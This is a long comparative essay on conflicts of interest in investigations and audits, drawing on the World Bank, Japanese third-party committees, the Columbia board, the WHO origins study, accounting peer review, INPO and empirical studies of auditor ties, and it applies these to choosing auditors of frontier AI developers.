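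Judging investigators by their conduct is reasonable once an investigation is finished, but it gives little help to someone choosing the team, who has no conduct to examine yet. It also requires an extensive record. The judges in Strasbourg could see from the case file which witnesses the prosecutor had questioned. An AI developer's customer usually gets only the report, so an appointing body that wants to rely on conduct must make sure that someone outside the team can later see the working papers.

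### The World Bank's two-year bar

If a development project funded by a World Bank loan harms people, they can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel. The panel's three members investigate whether the Bank broke its own policies. Because the Bank pays the panel that investigates it, the Bank's rules set fixed limits on who may serve.

Under the resolution that the World Bank (2025) adopted that March, people who have worked for the World Bank Group must wait two years after leaving before they can join the panel. The rule covers executive directors, their alternates and advisers, and staff, including consultants. If the engineer's old employer were the Bank, she would have to wait another six months. The wait would be the same whether she had designed the project under investigation or done unrelated work. *External Review* (2017), an assessment of the Bank's oversight bodies, traces the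 two-year rule to the 1993 resolution that set up the panel.

Besides the two-year bar on joining the panel, the Bank applies a case-by-case test. A panel member must stay out of any case in which she has a personal interest or "had significant involvement in any capacity". This rule has no time limit, so someone who helped to plan a dam in 2005 could join the panel today but could never investigate a complaint about that dam.

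Other rules deal with what members might hope for later. Each serves a single five-year term, and the executive directors can remove a member only for cause. Members can never work for the World Bank Group afterwards, so they have no reason to soften a report in the hope of a job there. In the consultations for *External Review*, people inside and outside the Bank overwhelmingly named the non-renewable term as the most important protection of the panel's independence. These are opinions, not measurements of any effect on the panel's findings, but they suggest that an appointing body should consider what a candidate could later gain from the institution as well as the candidate's past ties to it.

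The bars leave the Bank other ways to influence the panel. The Bank's president nominates the members, and the executive directors appoint them. In 2017 two board members and two of the Bank's managers made up the committee that selected candidates, according to Accountability Counsel's *2017 Inspection Panel Member Selection Process* (2017). Managers who cannot choose a recent colleague can still favor an outsider who seems unlikely to confront them. Accountability Counsel, which supports communities that bring complaints to the panel, wanted people from outside the Bank to take part in the selection. The panel must also take advice from the Bank's own legal department about the Bank's rights and obligations in each case.

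These rules may soon change, which matters because a fixed bar protects an investigator's independence only as long as the institution under investigation cannot easily repeal it. In June 2026 the Bank's boards agreed to merge the panel with two related bodies into a single mechanism that reports directly to them. The World Bank (2026) said that a principle of "non-regression" would guide the new rules, which should mean they are no weaker than the old ones. The boards approved the merger before anyone had written those rules, and civil society groups were worried about the new body's independence, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026).

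### Japan's third-party committees

Japanese companies often respond to a scandal by appointing a third-party committee, whose members are mostly lawyers, to establish the facts, find the causes and propose reforms. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations adopted guidelines for these committees on 15 July 2010 and revised them that December, according to *第三者委員会の調査報告書の公表等に関するお知らせ* (2020), the company Tenma's announcement of its own committee's report. The guidelines are still widely used. The law firm Atsumi & Sakai (2026) advises that when a scandal is large or may involve senior managers, stakeholders often accept only a committee that follows them.

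The guidelines define a third-party committee as one made up only of members independent of the company. The full definition, which the lawyer Kunihiro (2010) quotes in *第三者委員会と資本市場の規律*, a paper for a workshop at Japan's financial regulators, adds that the committee investigates on behalf of all stakeholders and publishes its results to them. Anyone with an interest in the company is ineligible. Tanabe & Partners' *企業不祥事における緊急対応策* (2018) explains that a lawyer on retainer to the company has such an interest. If a lawyer has only done some work for the company in the past, eligibility under the guidelines depends on the circumstances of the case.

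The guidelines do not cover former employees. A cautious company would probably reject our engineer because eighteen months is a short time and "only independent members" is a demanding phrase. A less cautious company could argue that a former employee is more like a lawyer who once did work for the company than one on retainer. It could also ignore the guidelines, which have no legal force. Fukui (2021), in *Third-Party Committees and the De Facto Power of Soft Law*, notes that companies set up these committees voluntarily and by contract, and that this blurs the line between them and internal investigations.

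Fukui objects less than most to insiders on the committee. He argues that complete independence does not exist, and that a committee of outsiders may not get a company's staff to cooperate. Insiders might get more information from staff and help the committee find deeper causes. He would therefore judge a committee partly by whether the main stakeholders object to its members and whether it restores public trust. His point about cooperation is plausible, but it supports using insiders as guides more than giving them a vote on the findings. Stakeholders also cannot object to a tie they do not know about, and a committee could restore trust by hiding what it found.

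A dispute at Kansai Electric Power shows that a tie can also begin after the investigation. In 2019 Japanese media reported that directors and others at the company had accepted large sums from local people connected with its nuclear business. After a third-party committee reported, the company appointed four lawyers to a second committee to examine whether its directors were liable for damages, and announced that these lawyers were outsiders with no interest in the matter. The company then sued former directors, and two of the four lawyers represented it in court. The former directors asked the court to exclude the two lawyers. An appeal court agreed, but the Supreme Court of Japan reversed that decision in *訴訟代理人による訴訟行為の排除を求める申立て却下決定に対する抗告審の取消決定に対する許可抗告事件* (2022).

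The judges applied the rules on lawyers' conduct and did not decide whether the committee had been independent. Its members could still go on to act for the company, whereas members of the World Bank's panel could not later work for the Bank. A reader of the committee's report may reasonably wonder whether its members expected further work from the company.

### Acting inspectors general

The United States has a related problem with inspectors general, the officials who audit and investigate federal agencies from within. When one leaves, someone else has to run the office until a successor arrives. GAO reported in 2018 that most inspector general posts had been vacant at least once between fiscal years 2007 and 2016, some of them for years.

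For a long time the president could fill such a gap with a senior official from the agency itself. In May 2020, Howard Elliott became acting inspector general of the Department of Transportation while still running its pipeline and hazardous materials agency. His tie was much stronger than the engineer's, because he was still one of the managers his office audited. Under the Yellow Book, this is a clear management participation threat. Even if he had stayed out of audits of his own agency, he would still have answered to the secretary of transportation in one job while investigating the secretary's department in the other.

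Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the inspector general's deputy normally takes over. If the president prefers someone else, that person must work in an inspector general's office and have done so for at least 90 of the previous 365 days. This rule prevents appointments like Elliott's, but it depends only on where people work now. If the engineer had left the Department of Transportation eighteen months ago for a senior post in its inspector general's office, she could become the acting head and oversee her old colleagues. The Yellow Book would still require her to address her own ties.

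### Fixed bars against case-by-case standards

The engineer would be ineligible for the World Bank's panel but probably acceptable to the European Court of Human Rights. In Britain a minister would decide whether she could serve, and in Japan the company would. The outcomes differ partly because the rules serve different purposes. The World Bank needs people who can investigate any complaint for five years, while a British minister chooses a panel for one set of events. The outcomes also differ because some rules automatically exclude people with certain ties, while others set standards that someone must apply to each case.

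Fixed bars exclude some harmless people, such as a translator who left the Bank 23 months ago, and admit others with serious ties that the rule does not mention. On its own, the bar would admit an economist who left 25 months ago, even if she had designed the policy under investigation, and a Bank consultant's husband who had never worked for the Bank himself. The Bank's separate rule on personal interests and past involvement catches some of these people, but applying it requires the judgement that a fixed bar is supposed to avoid.

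In return, a fixed bar is easy to check. Anyone who knows when the engineer left can work out whether she may serve, and she can plan around the rule. The main drawback is that it excludes qualified people, which matters more in a small field. The World Bank needs three panel members and can search most of the world for them. A two-year bar on former employees of a frontier AI developer would shrink an already small field and exclude the people with the most recent knowledge, since someone who left two years ago may never have seen the systems under audit.

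Case-by-case standards can keep the translator and exclude the economist, but competent people apply them to the same facts and disagree. In *Lawal*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal applied the observer test and found no real possibility of bias, according to the judgment on BAILII. Most of the Court of Appeal judges agreed, but the House of Lords decided otherwise. A few years later, Britain's Competition Commission investigated the airport operator BAA. One of the commission's investigators advised a pension fund with links to a BAA rival, Manchester Airports Group. During the investigation, BAA put Gatwick Airport up for sale, and the fund and Manchester Airports Group joined a consortium that bid for it, according to Local Government Lawyer. A tribunal held in 2009 that these ties gave an appearance of bias, but the Court of Appeal held in 2010 that they did not.

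Disagreements like these are hard to avoid because the fair-minded observer is a fiction, as Groves (2009) notes in *The Rule Against Bias*. Judges decide what they think a sensible outsider would conclude, and they may not be typical outsiders. A judge who has worked with barristers throughout a long career may find a professional friendship less worrying than a member of the public would.

The disputes also take a long time and tend to come after the work is done. Magill's audit covered accounts from as early as 1987, and the argument over whether he was biased ended in December 2001. A court that finds bias that late can quash the findings, but it cannot recover the lost time or the evidence that has since disappeared. A late finding of bias against a former employee on an AI audit could be just as wasteful, because the developer might have replaced the model before a new team could start.

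Who applies the standard may matter more than how it is worded. According to the report of the House of Lords case *Porter v Magill* (2001), objectors asked Magill to stand down, and he decided for himself that he need not. British ministers choose the panels that may examine their own departments, and Japanese companies choose their own committees. All of them can apply a flexible standard honestly, but it also gives them room to justify choosing the candidate they already wanted.

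This is the best argument for fixed bars, and it is stronger when an AI developer appoints its own auditor. A fixed bar on recent employees then takes one decision away from a party with a stake in the result, and outsiders can check that the developer obeyed it. If a regulator with no stake appoints the auditor, it has less reason to accept a fixed bar that excludes good people. It can weigh the engineer's old job, her two friends and the subject of the audit, as long as it does so before the work starts and publishes its reasons.

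## Four reviews carried out by an institution's own circle

Legal rules settle who may join a team, usually before the team has found anything, but they reveal little about how people with ties behave once they start work. Four past reviews give some idea. NASA appointed the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and the World Health Organization (WHO) worked with China to study where COVID-19 came from. American accounting firms and nuclear operators each set up schemes to review their own peers.

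### The Columbia Accident Investigation Board

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated an investigation board the same morning under a plan dating from the loss of Challenger in 1986. Most seats went automatically to the holders of certain government posts, such as the Air Force's chief of safety. O'Keefe picked the chairman, retired admiral Harold Gehman, though the two men barely knew each other, according to The Space Review's *The Gehman Board*.

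Seven of the eight original voting members of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board came from outside NASA. The eighth, Scott Hubbard, ran a NASA research centre. The board's *The Investigation* (2003) records that NASA also supplied the board's lawyer, its first administrators and two non-voting members. BG Falcon Media reported that critics asked whether a panel O'Keefe had named within hours of the accident could be objective about his agency.

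The board's charter was a bigger problem than its membership. Outsiders would have had most of the votes, but NASA employees approved by O'Keefe would have drafted the final report. The board would also have had to follow NASA's policies and coordinate the report's submission with O'Keefe. Congressman Bart Gordon listed these faults in the charter in a letter to President Bush, reproduced in SpaceRef's *Gordon Says Columbia Commission Changes Short of Goal* (2003).

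Gordon told O'Keefe at a hearing on 12 February that these rules would not pass "anybody's smell test of independence" (hearing transcript, U.S. Congress, *Space Shuttle Columbia*, 2003). Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, had spoken to Gehman and thought he was determined to be independent, but still wanted the charter rewritten to match everyone's promises. O'Keefe amended the charter that day. Gehman no longer had to coordinate with NASA or wait for its approval on any part of the investigation, according to a NASA statement carried by SpaceNews.

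The board wanted more than this, and asked for its own staff, budget and records, the right to publish minority opinions, and a report that would reach Congress, the public and NASA at the same time. On 18 February, O'Keefe signed a charter based on these principles. Under the text SpaceRef published as *Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) Charter* (2003), NASA kept some influence over the support staff. O'Keefe still approved the members of a NASA task force that could help prepare the report, but the board decided how much of that help to accept.

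David Acheson, who had served on the commission that investigated Challenger, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that the board would struggle to be independent enough without members from outside government. By 5 March it had added five people, including a retired company chief executive and a Nobel laureate in physics. Another of the five, Sally Ride, had flown on the shuttle as a NASA astronaut.

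Gehman also wrote to O'Keefe on 25 February, asking that the senior managers responsible for Columbia's last flight stop supporting the investigation. Defense Daily reported that O'Keefe decided three days later not to move them, but according to the board, he did reassign several of the NASA staff who were assisting the board.

Some objections outlasted all these changes. In *NASA's Space Shuttle Columbia*, Marcia Smith (2003), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reported that July that critics still disliked the board's origins and its pay, which came from NASA funds. She added that the outside members had become federal employees, which exempted the board from a law on open meetings. The board replied that its members needed protection from lawsuits and that the law did not suit full-time investigators.

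The board also depended on NASA for evidence. About 60 per cent of the pages in its database came from NASA's liaison team. To protect itself, the board moved its files from a NASA system to a server run by the Justice Department and its contractors, where the liaison team could not read the board's own documents. It also hired technical staff, led by a Navy nuclear engineer, to decide which NASA analyses needed checking and to run independent tests.

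Testing mattered because the engineers closest to the shuttle had already judged it safe. While Columbia was in orbit, Boeing studied the possible damage from a piece of insulating foam that hit the shuttle during launch, and concluded that it posed no danger. In July the board had a similar piece fired at a wing panel from another shuttle, and it made a hole 16 inches across, Smith reported.

The final report, *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* by Gehman, Barry and colleagues, came out in August 2003. It blamed NASA's management practices as much as the foam. In the chapter on organisational causes, the board described the attitudes and decisions of shuttle managers and engineers as "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic".

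NASA accepted these findings, and later work supported the physical ones. O'Keefe appointed another group to check whether NASA had carried out the 15 recommendations the board wanted done before the next flight. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) found that NASA had fully met 12. It had not fully met the most important one, because the fuel tank could still shed debris that might cripple a shuttle. The group published this unwelcome finding even though NASA had appointed it.

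The findings about culture are harder to check. Gehman said in 2013 that he did not know whether NASA's culture had changed, because the board no longer existed and Congress had never asked it back, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CAIB Chairman Hal Gehman*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had testified before the board, describes in the peer-reviewed *NASA Revisited* (2006) how her theories reached policymakers through conversation, networks and professional standing. Her account is valuable because she was there, but her involvement also means she is not a detached judge of whether the board was right.

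### The WHO-convened study of the origins of COVID-19

According to WHO, its member states asked its director-general in May 2020 to help identify the animal source of the virus and determine how it reached humans. That wording already assumed an animal source. Chinese and WHO experts then agreed on a plan for the work in China, according to China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021). A team of international and Chinese experts carried out the work in January and February 2021, and WHO (2021) published the results as a joint report.

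One of the international experts was Peter Daszak, the president of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that had used American government grants to fund research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The institute was the laboratory most often suspected of leaking the virus, and if the team had traced the outbreak there, EcoHealth would have faced hard questions about its part in the institute's research. Under the Yellow Book, this would be a self-interest threat, and probably a familiarity threat as well, whatever Daszak actually thought. WHO had him serve as a private individual rather than as EcoHealth's representative, but he still had the same interest in the outcome.

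Daszak knew the institute's research better than most virologists outside China, but he could have supplied that knowledge as a witness or adviser, without a say in how the team rated the laboratory hypothesis. The difficulty with the Chinese experts was that their government had a large stake in the answer and controlled most of the records they would need.

The team considered four routes the virus might have taken to people and thought the most likely was through an intermediate animal, according to CIDRAP's *Report on COVID origins highlights clues to animal-human jump*. The team rated a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", Moritsugu (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

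The director-general of WHO, which had convened the study, did not defend that rating. On the day of publication, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said he did not believe the assessment had been extensive enough, and 14 governments issued a statement of shared concerns about the study, Health Policy Watch reported. In a statement reproduced by WOAH, the World Organisation for Animal Health, Tedros also said that "all hypotheses remain on the table", in effect declining to rule out what the study had almost ruled out.

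NASA changed the Columbia board's terms within weeks of appointing it. WHO made its main change only after the joint report, when it launched a new advisory group in July 2021, according to WHO. In June 2025 the group's 27 members reported that they had never received much of the information they needed, and Tedros again appealed to China for it, according to WHO (2025). *WHO accuses China of withholding Covid-19 genetic data* (Barrie, 2025) reported that the members considered an animal origin the "best supported hypothesis".

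The first team's preferred explanation has therefore held up better than its confidence about the laboratory. The evidence was too thin for such confidence, but this does not show that Daszak's tie influenced the rating, because an expert with no link to the institute would have faced the same missing records. His presence still gave sceptics a reason to dismiss the rating without examining the evidence for it.

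### Peer review and Arthur Andersen

In 1977 the American accounting profession set up a section for firms that audited public companies. Each member firm had to let other accountants test whether it followed its own quality controls. The Public Oversight Board (2002), which the profession funded, supervised this peer review. Reviews took place every three years, according to CNN (2002), and a firm could usually choose which firm reviewed it.

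The reviewers competed with the firm under review for clients, which gave them a reason to be harsh. But they also had reasons to be lenient, because they knew that another firm would soon review their own work and that a scandal at one large firm could bring stricter regulation for all of them.

Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, another of the five largest accounting firms, in 1998 and reported no problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte was reviewing Andersen again in 2001 when Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited, collapsed. Andersen had been earning about $1 million a week from Enron in audit and consulting fees, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001).

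An obvious objection to Deloitte's review of Andersen was that it might have missed the office that audited Enron. Andersen's chief executive, Joe Berardino, announced that Deloitte would extend the review to more offices, including Houston. Deloitte said it had decided on the extra checks independently. Both accounts may be true, but a reader could not tell from them which firm controlled the review's scope.

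Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte found faults in Andersen's documentation and in its communication with clients' audit committees, but gave it a clean opinion overall. Andersen pointed out that the opinion had stayed clean even after Deloitte looked at Houston.

In fairness to Deloitte, a peer review tested a firm's general controls, and a firm with decent controls can still carry out one disastrous audit. But that also made the opinion of little use to investors, who wanted to know whether they could trust the accounts Andersen had approved. The Public Oversight Board voted on 20 January 2002 to dissolve itself and closed on 1 May. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August.

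The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) backed peer review, but this might not have much reassured an investor who distrusted the firms' reviews of one another. CNN, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a study of accounting commissioned by the SEC's former chairman, Arthur Levitt, had "just petered out" under his successor, Harvey Pitt. CNN said there was no specific information that Pitt had cancelled the study, but he had previously worked as a lawyer for all five of the largest accounting firms.

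In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which employs its own inspectors, to replace peer review for auditors of public companies. In 2011 the PCAOB published its first account of faults that one of the four remaining large firms, Deloitte, had failed to fix. The inspectors had found that Deloitte repeatedly failed to support assumptions in the audits they examined, according to Treasury & Risk (2011).

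The inspection took place in 2007, so the public waited about four years to read this. The PCAOB gives firms at least a year to correct their faults and publishes its criticisms only if they do not. This gives firms a good reason to improve, but it also means that an investor may rely on an auditor for years without knowing about the faults inspectors found.

### Peer review of nuclear plants

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They pay for it, and their executives sit on its board. INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes INPO's permanent staff as well as engineers and operators on loan from other companies, whose plants also receive these visits.

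As in accounting, the reviewers come from the industry and expect to be reviewed in turn. But nuclear operators have more to lose than accounting firms do if they review another company too leniently. Three Mile Island damaged public confidence in every reactor in the country, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. When Andersen collapsed, its rivals could take over its clients.

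The main objection to INPO is secrecy. A plant's managers receive its report and score but the public does not, so people who live near the plant have to trust a process whose results they cannot read. INPO's defenders argue that staff speak more freely when their admissions will not be published. The score still has consequences, because the industry's insurer considers it when setting premiums.

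Private criticism did not always work. INPO complained for years about the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, but it could not order the plant to shut down, and the problems were not fixed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered a shutdown in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's directors, and the company's leadership changed the following year.

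INPO's teams and the NRC's inspectors both missed serious damage at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid in one place. The damage had grown for years while both groups visited the plant. No American reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but better equipment, federal inspections and INPO could each explain part of that record. Because INPO keeps its reports private, outsiders cannot compare its findings with what later happened at each plant.

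### The four reviews compared

| Feature | Columbia board | WHO-convened study | Peer review of Andersen | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over scope | The board, under its revised charter | Agreed between WHO and Chinese experts | Set by the profession; unclear who widened it | INPO |
| Access to evidence | Broad, with independent tests | Important records missing | Andersen's files, including Houston's | Broad access to plants and staff |
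| Control of the report | The board | Shared with the Chinese experts | Deloitte | INPO, but the report stays private |
| Members without ties | Several, alongside a NASA official | Some of the international experts | None outside the profession | Few, since the industry funds the permanent staff |
| Regulator behind the review | None, but Congress pressed NASA | None able to compel China | The SEC, at a distance | The NRC, with its own inspectors |

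The Columbia board and the WHO-convened study differed most clearly in their access to evidence. Both relied on evidence from an institution or government with something to lose, but NASA answered hundreds of written requests and the board could test the answers. Membership explains less of the difference between the two reviews. The Columbia board blamed NASA's management even though Hubbard kept his vote on the board while he was a NASA official. The WHO-convened study included experts with no link to the Wuhan laboratory, but they could not make up for the missing records.

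Who controls the report also seems to matter, especially when the auditee has appointed the team. Under the Columbia board's early charter, NASA's staff could have softened a finding before any outside member saw a draft. Reading the draft closely would not have protected the board, because its members would not have known what the staff had left out.

Deloitte's review of Andersen shows the risk of relying on access and control alone. Deloitte could examine the files and write its own opinion, but nobody on the team came from outside the profession, and the review addressed a narrower question than the one investors cared about. A regulator seems to help most when it inspects the same work itself, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. If frontier AI developers reviewed one another, they would have expert reviewers from the start, but they would still need a regulator like the NRC to act when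 a developer ignored the criticism.

Four cases cannot prove any of this. They are well known partly because something went badly wrong, and historians would seldom write about a peer review that quietly prevented a disaster. The reviews also had different tasks. A board with physical wreckage and a cooperative agency had a better chance of finding a clear answer than a team looking for the origin of a virus a year later. Several features changed together at NASA, so nobody can say which of them made the report severe, or whether Gehman would have written the same report under the original charter.

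People can also mistake severity for accuracy. They tend to believe an investigator who criticises the institution that appointed him, and the Columbia board gained credibility that way. The foam test is a better reason to trust the board's account of the physical cause, because the test could have contradicted that account. The board had no comparable test for its conclusions about NASA's culture.

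## What studies show about ties and audit findings

The four reviews in the previous section differed in too many ways to show how the reviewers' ties affected their findings. Accountants and economists have tried to isolate that effect in much larger samples by comparing auditors, inspectors and grant reviewers who have ties with those who don't. Their results conflict, partly because a tie can help an auditor find problems but also make her less willing to report them.

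### Discovery and reporting

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This is one of the two most cited definitions in the field, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*. Because both things must happen, the probability is a product:

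probability of discovering the breach × probability of reporting it once discovered

Discovery depends mostly on the auditor's competence and access, and reporting depends mostly on independence.

Suppose an AI developer has broken its own rule about who may copy its most valuable model. The body that appoints the auditor can choose an outsider who has never worked in the industry or an insider who used to work for the developer. It could also have the insider search for breaches and the outsider write the report. The probabilities in this table are invented.

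| Arrangement | Discovers the breach | Reports it if discovered | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider alone | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Insider alone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Insider searches, outsider reports | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 at best |

On these numbers, the insider reports more breaches than the outsider, even though she leaves out three in ten of those she finds. She loses this advantage if her probability of reporting a breach she finds falls below about 0.54, because 0.70 × 0.54 is about 0.38, the share the outsider reports. An appointing body can test how well she knows the developer's systems, but not whether her probability of reporting is 0.70 or 0.50.

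Her average reporting rate may also be higher than her rate for the breaches that matter most. Suppose half of all breaches are minor and half are serious, and she reports 95 per cent of the minor ones she finds but only 45 per cent of the serious ones. Her average is still 70 per cent, but her probability of both finding and reporting a serious breach is 0.70 × 0.45, or about 0.32, which is lower than the outsider's 0.38.

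Splitting the work gives 0.665 only if the insider passes on everything she finds. If she withholds the three in ten findings she would have left out of her own report, the result is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 0.47, which is slightly worse than letting her write the report herself. She would have to pass on more than about 74 per cent of her findings for the split to be better. Some auditors already divide their work roughly this way. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, describes cybersecurity audits of American nuclear plants in which internal auditors help public bodies collect the evidence, but only the public bodies judge it.

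A reader can use the same numbers to interpret a clean report, one that lists no breaches. Suppose the reader put the chance of a breach at 20 per cent beforehand. The outsider misses or omits 62 per cent of breaches, so after his clean report the chance is still about 13 per cent. It is about 11 per cent after a clean report from the insider and about 8 per cent after one from the best version of the split. On these assumptions, a clean report from anyone leaves a good deal of doubt, and the choice of auditor changes that doubt less than a reader might expect.

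DeAngelo's formula leaves out false alarms, so it can't measure the harm done when an auditor who resents the auditee reports breaches that never happened. It is still useful for sorting the research, because in most studies researchers observe only what auditors reported and have to guess what the auditors discovered.

### Auditors who go to work for the client

Accounting researchers have often studied the tie that forms when an auditor takes a job with a client and their former colleagues continue to audit that client. AI developers could easily create the same tie, since they recruit from the organisations that evaluate them.

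Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, found larger abnormal accruals in the 1998 and 1999 accounts of companies that employed a former partner of their current auditor as an officer or director. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet turned into cash, such as sales that customers have still to pay for, and managers have some freedom in estimating them. Abnormal accruals are the part that a statistical model can't explain, so researchers treat them as a sign that managers may have stretched the figures and the auditor let them. The result held in a comparison with companies that had performed similarly. Companies with a former partner were also more likely than expected to just meet analysts' profit forecasts, which is consistent with managers adjusting the figures to reach a target.

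Other researchers have doubted whether abnormal accruals measure bad auditing. *Do Social Ties between External Auditors and Audit Committee Members Affect Audit Quality?* (He, Pittman and colleagues, 2017) used other measures. An earlier draft by He and colleagues quotes the PCAOB, which inspects American audit firms, as finding no direct statistical relationship between the size of an abnormal accrual and the chance that its inspectors would detect an audit failure. If the PCAOB is right, Menon and Williams may have found companies with unusual accounts rather than auditors who were lenient with former colleagues.

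An audit opinion is a more direct measure, because the auditor writes it. Lennox (2005), in *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, found that companies were significantly more likely to receive a clean opinion, meaning one without reservations, if an executive had previously worked for their audit firm. This was true both when the auditor had gone to work for the client (71.3 per cent of these cases) and when the company had hired an executive's former audit firm. Lennox also found that executives with this tie were less likely than others to leave after a clean opinion, which suggested to him that companies then valued the tie more. But companies that hire former auditors may receive more clean opinions because they keep better accounts.

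Christensen, Omer and colleagues (2019), in *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a closely related tie. They studied clients of the four largest audit firms between 2004 and 2012. Some of these clients had a former partner of their audit firm on the audit committee, the group of directors who hire and oversee the auditor. The researchers reweighted the sample so that companies with and without such a member were similar in other respects. Companies with such a member were less likely to have to correct their accounts later and less likely to be late in reporting a serious weakness in their financial controls. They also paid 3.0 per cent less for their audits on average.

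One likely explanation for the conflicting results is the new employee's role. A finance director may want the company's profit to look good, whereas an audit committee member is supposed to want accurate accounts. An auditor who trusts the committee member can ask better questions and get support in an argument with management. The studies also cover different periods. Menon and Williams used accounts from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which introduced a one-year cooling-off period before an auditor could move into a job overseeing a client's financial reporting. Christensen and colleagues conclude that rules keeping former partners off audit committees could delay improvements in auditing. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, paid for their project, and one of the researchers acknowledged money from the Deloitte Foundation.

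The same research found that companies with a former partner on the committee were significantly less likely to dismiss that partner's old firm, a sign of loyalty. Christensen and colleagues found no evidence that this loyalty made the audits worse, but it could in other circumstances, because a loyal committee may be slow to dismiss a bad auditor.

All these studies begin after somebody has changed jobs, so they reveal little about how an auditor behaves while she is hoping for an offer. That hope could make her lenient, because she wants the auditee's managers to like her, or more careful, if the auditee hires people for their skill at finding faults. Lennox's figure of 71.3 per cent does show that moves from auditor to client accounted for most of the ties he found.

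### Auditors and clients who went to the same university

A former job gives an auditor both knowledge of an institution and loyalty to people in it, so a study of former jobs measures the combined effect of the two. A shared university is more useful to a researcher because it might make an auditor trust someone but gives her no special knowledge of how a company keeps its books. These ties also form long before the audit, so it is less likely that something about the audit caused them.

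Most of this work comes from China, where auditors sign their reports by name and researchers can look up where they studied. Guan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, found that auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion if they had attended the same university as the client's executives. The pattern was especially clear for clients in financial trouble, which most need a sceptical auditor. Companies whose auditor had such a tie were also more likely to revise their profits downward later.

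He et al. studied ties between auditors and members of the audit committee. A draft of their paper used 6,998 annual observations of listed companies from 2004 to 2010. In about 18 per cent of them, at least one committee member had attended the same university as one of the auditors who signed the report. Where this tie existed, auditors issued fewer modified opinions (those with a reservation or an explanatory note).

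He and colleagues tested whether that result had an innocent explanation by checking what happened to the companies afterwards. Companies with connected auditors were more likely to have to correct their earlier accounts, and regulators were more likely to punish them for misreporting. This would not be expected if the auditors had simply raised fewer false alarms because they trusted the committee, or had persuaded managers to correct the accounts before publication so that no reservation was needed.

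The draft gives these results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event with and without the tie. The table converts them into rates using the overall frequency of each event in the sample. These rates are approximate because the conversion does not account for the differences between companies that the researchers adjusted for.

| Event | Odds ratio | Rate without a school tie | Rate with a school tie |
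|---|---|---|---|
| Modified opinion | 0.665 | about 8.1% | about 5.5% |
| Later correction of the accounts | 1.357 | about 10.8% | about 14.1% |
| Later punishment for misreporting | 1.70 | about 2.2% | about 3.7% |

These differences are substantial for so weak a tie, since two people can attend the same university without ever meeting. But most companies with a connected auditor never had to correct their accounts, so the fact that an auditor and a committee member attended the same university is little reason, on its own, to assume that a particular audit was bad.

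He and colleagues also claim that the effect is generally concentrated where ties are more salient, such as when the connected committee member chairs the committee or studied in the same department as the auditor. In the draft, the effect on opinions was statistically significant for committee chairs and not for other members, but the researchers found no difference when they compared the two groups directly. The comparison between the same department and different departments gave the same result. Closer ties could reasonably be expected to matter more, but these results don't establish that they do.

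The draft also complicates what Guan and colleagues found about executives. Once He and colleagues accounted for ties to the audit committee, ties to the chief executive or the board's chair no longer had a clear effect on audit opinions. Only about 1.2 per cent of their observations had a tie to either, so the sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

The two studies also provide limited confirmation of each other because Donghui Wu worked on both and both used Chinese companies. CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing*, a summary of the two studies, describes China as having weak law enforcement and an economy based on *guanxi*, or personal connections. School ties might matter less elsewhere. The draft by He and colleagues cites a study of South Korea by Kwon and Yi, who found that social ties between auditors and chief executives were associated with better accruals. But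 research by Hossain, held at the Australian National University, linked connections between directors and audit partners to fewer qualified opinions, in which auditors state a reservation. As with Lennox's results, fewer reservations could mean either lenient auditors or better accounts.

According to CUHK Business School, school ties had a weaker effect when the audit firm was large or based far from the client. Large firms presumably have more reputation to lose and better methods, while distance gives auditors and executives fewer chances to become close. An AI evaluator lacks both protections if it has fewer than 50 staff and shares a building with people from the companies it tests.

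### Inspectors who return to the same factory

Familiarity can also come from the audit work itself. Many large companies hire auditors to check whether the factories that supply them obey rules on child labour, working hours and safety. People can die when auditors miss a fault. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected standard for working conditions, and a few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

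In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, using records from one of the world's largest firms conducting such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the factory paid for the audit or when the team was all male.

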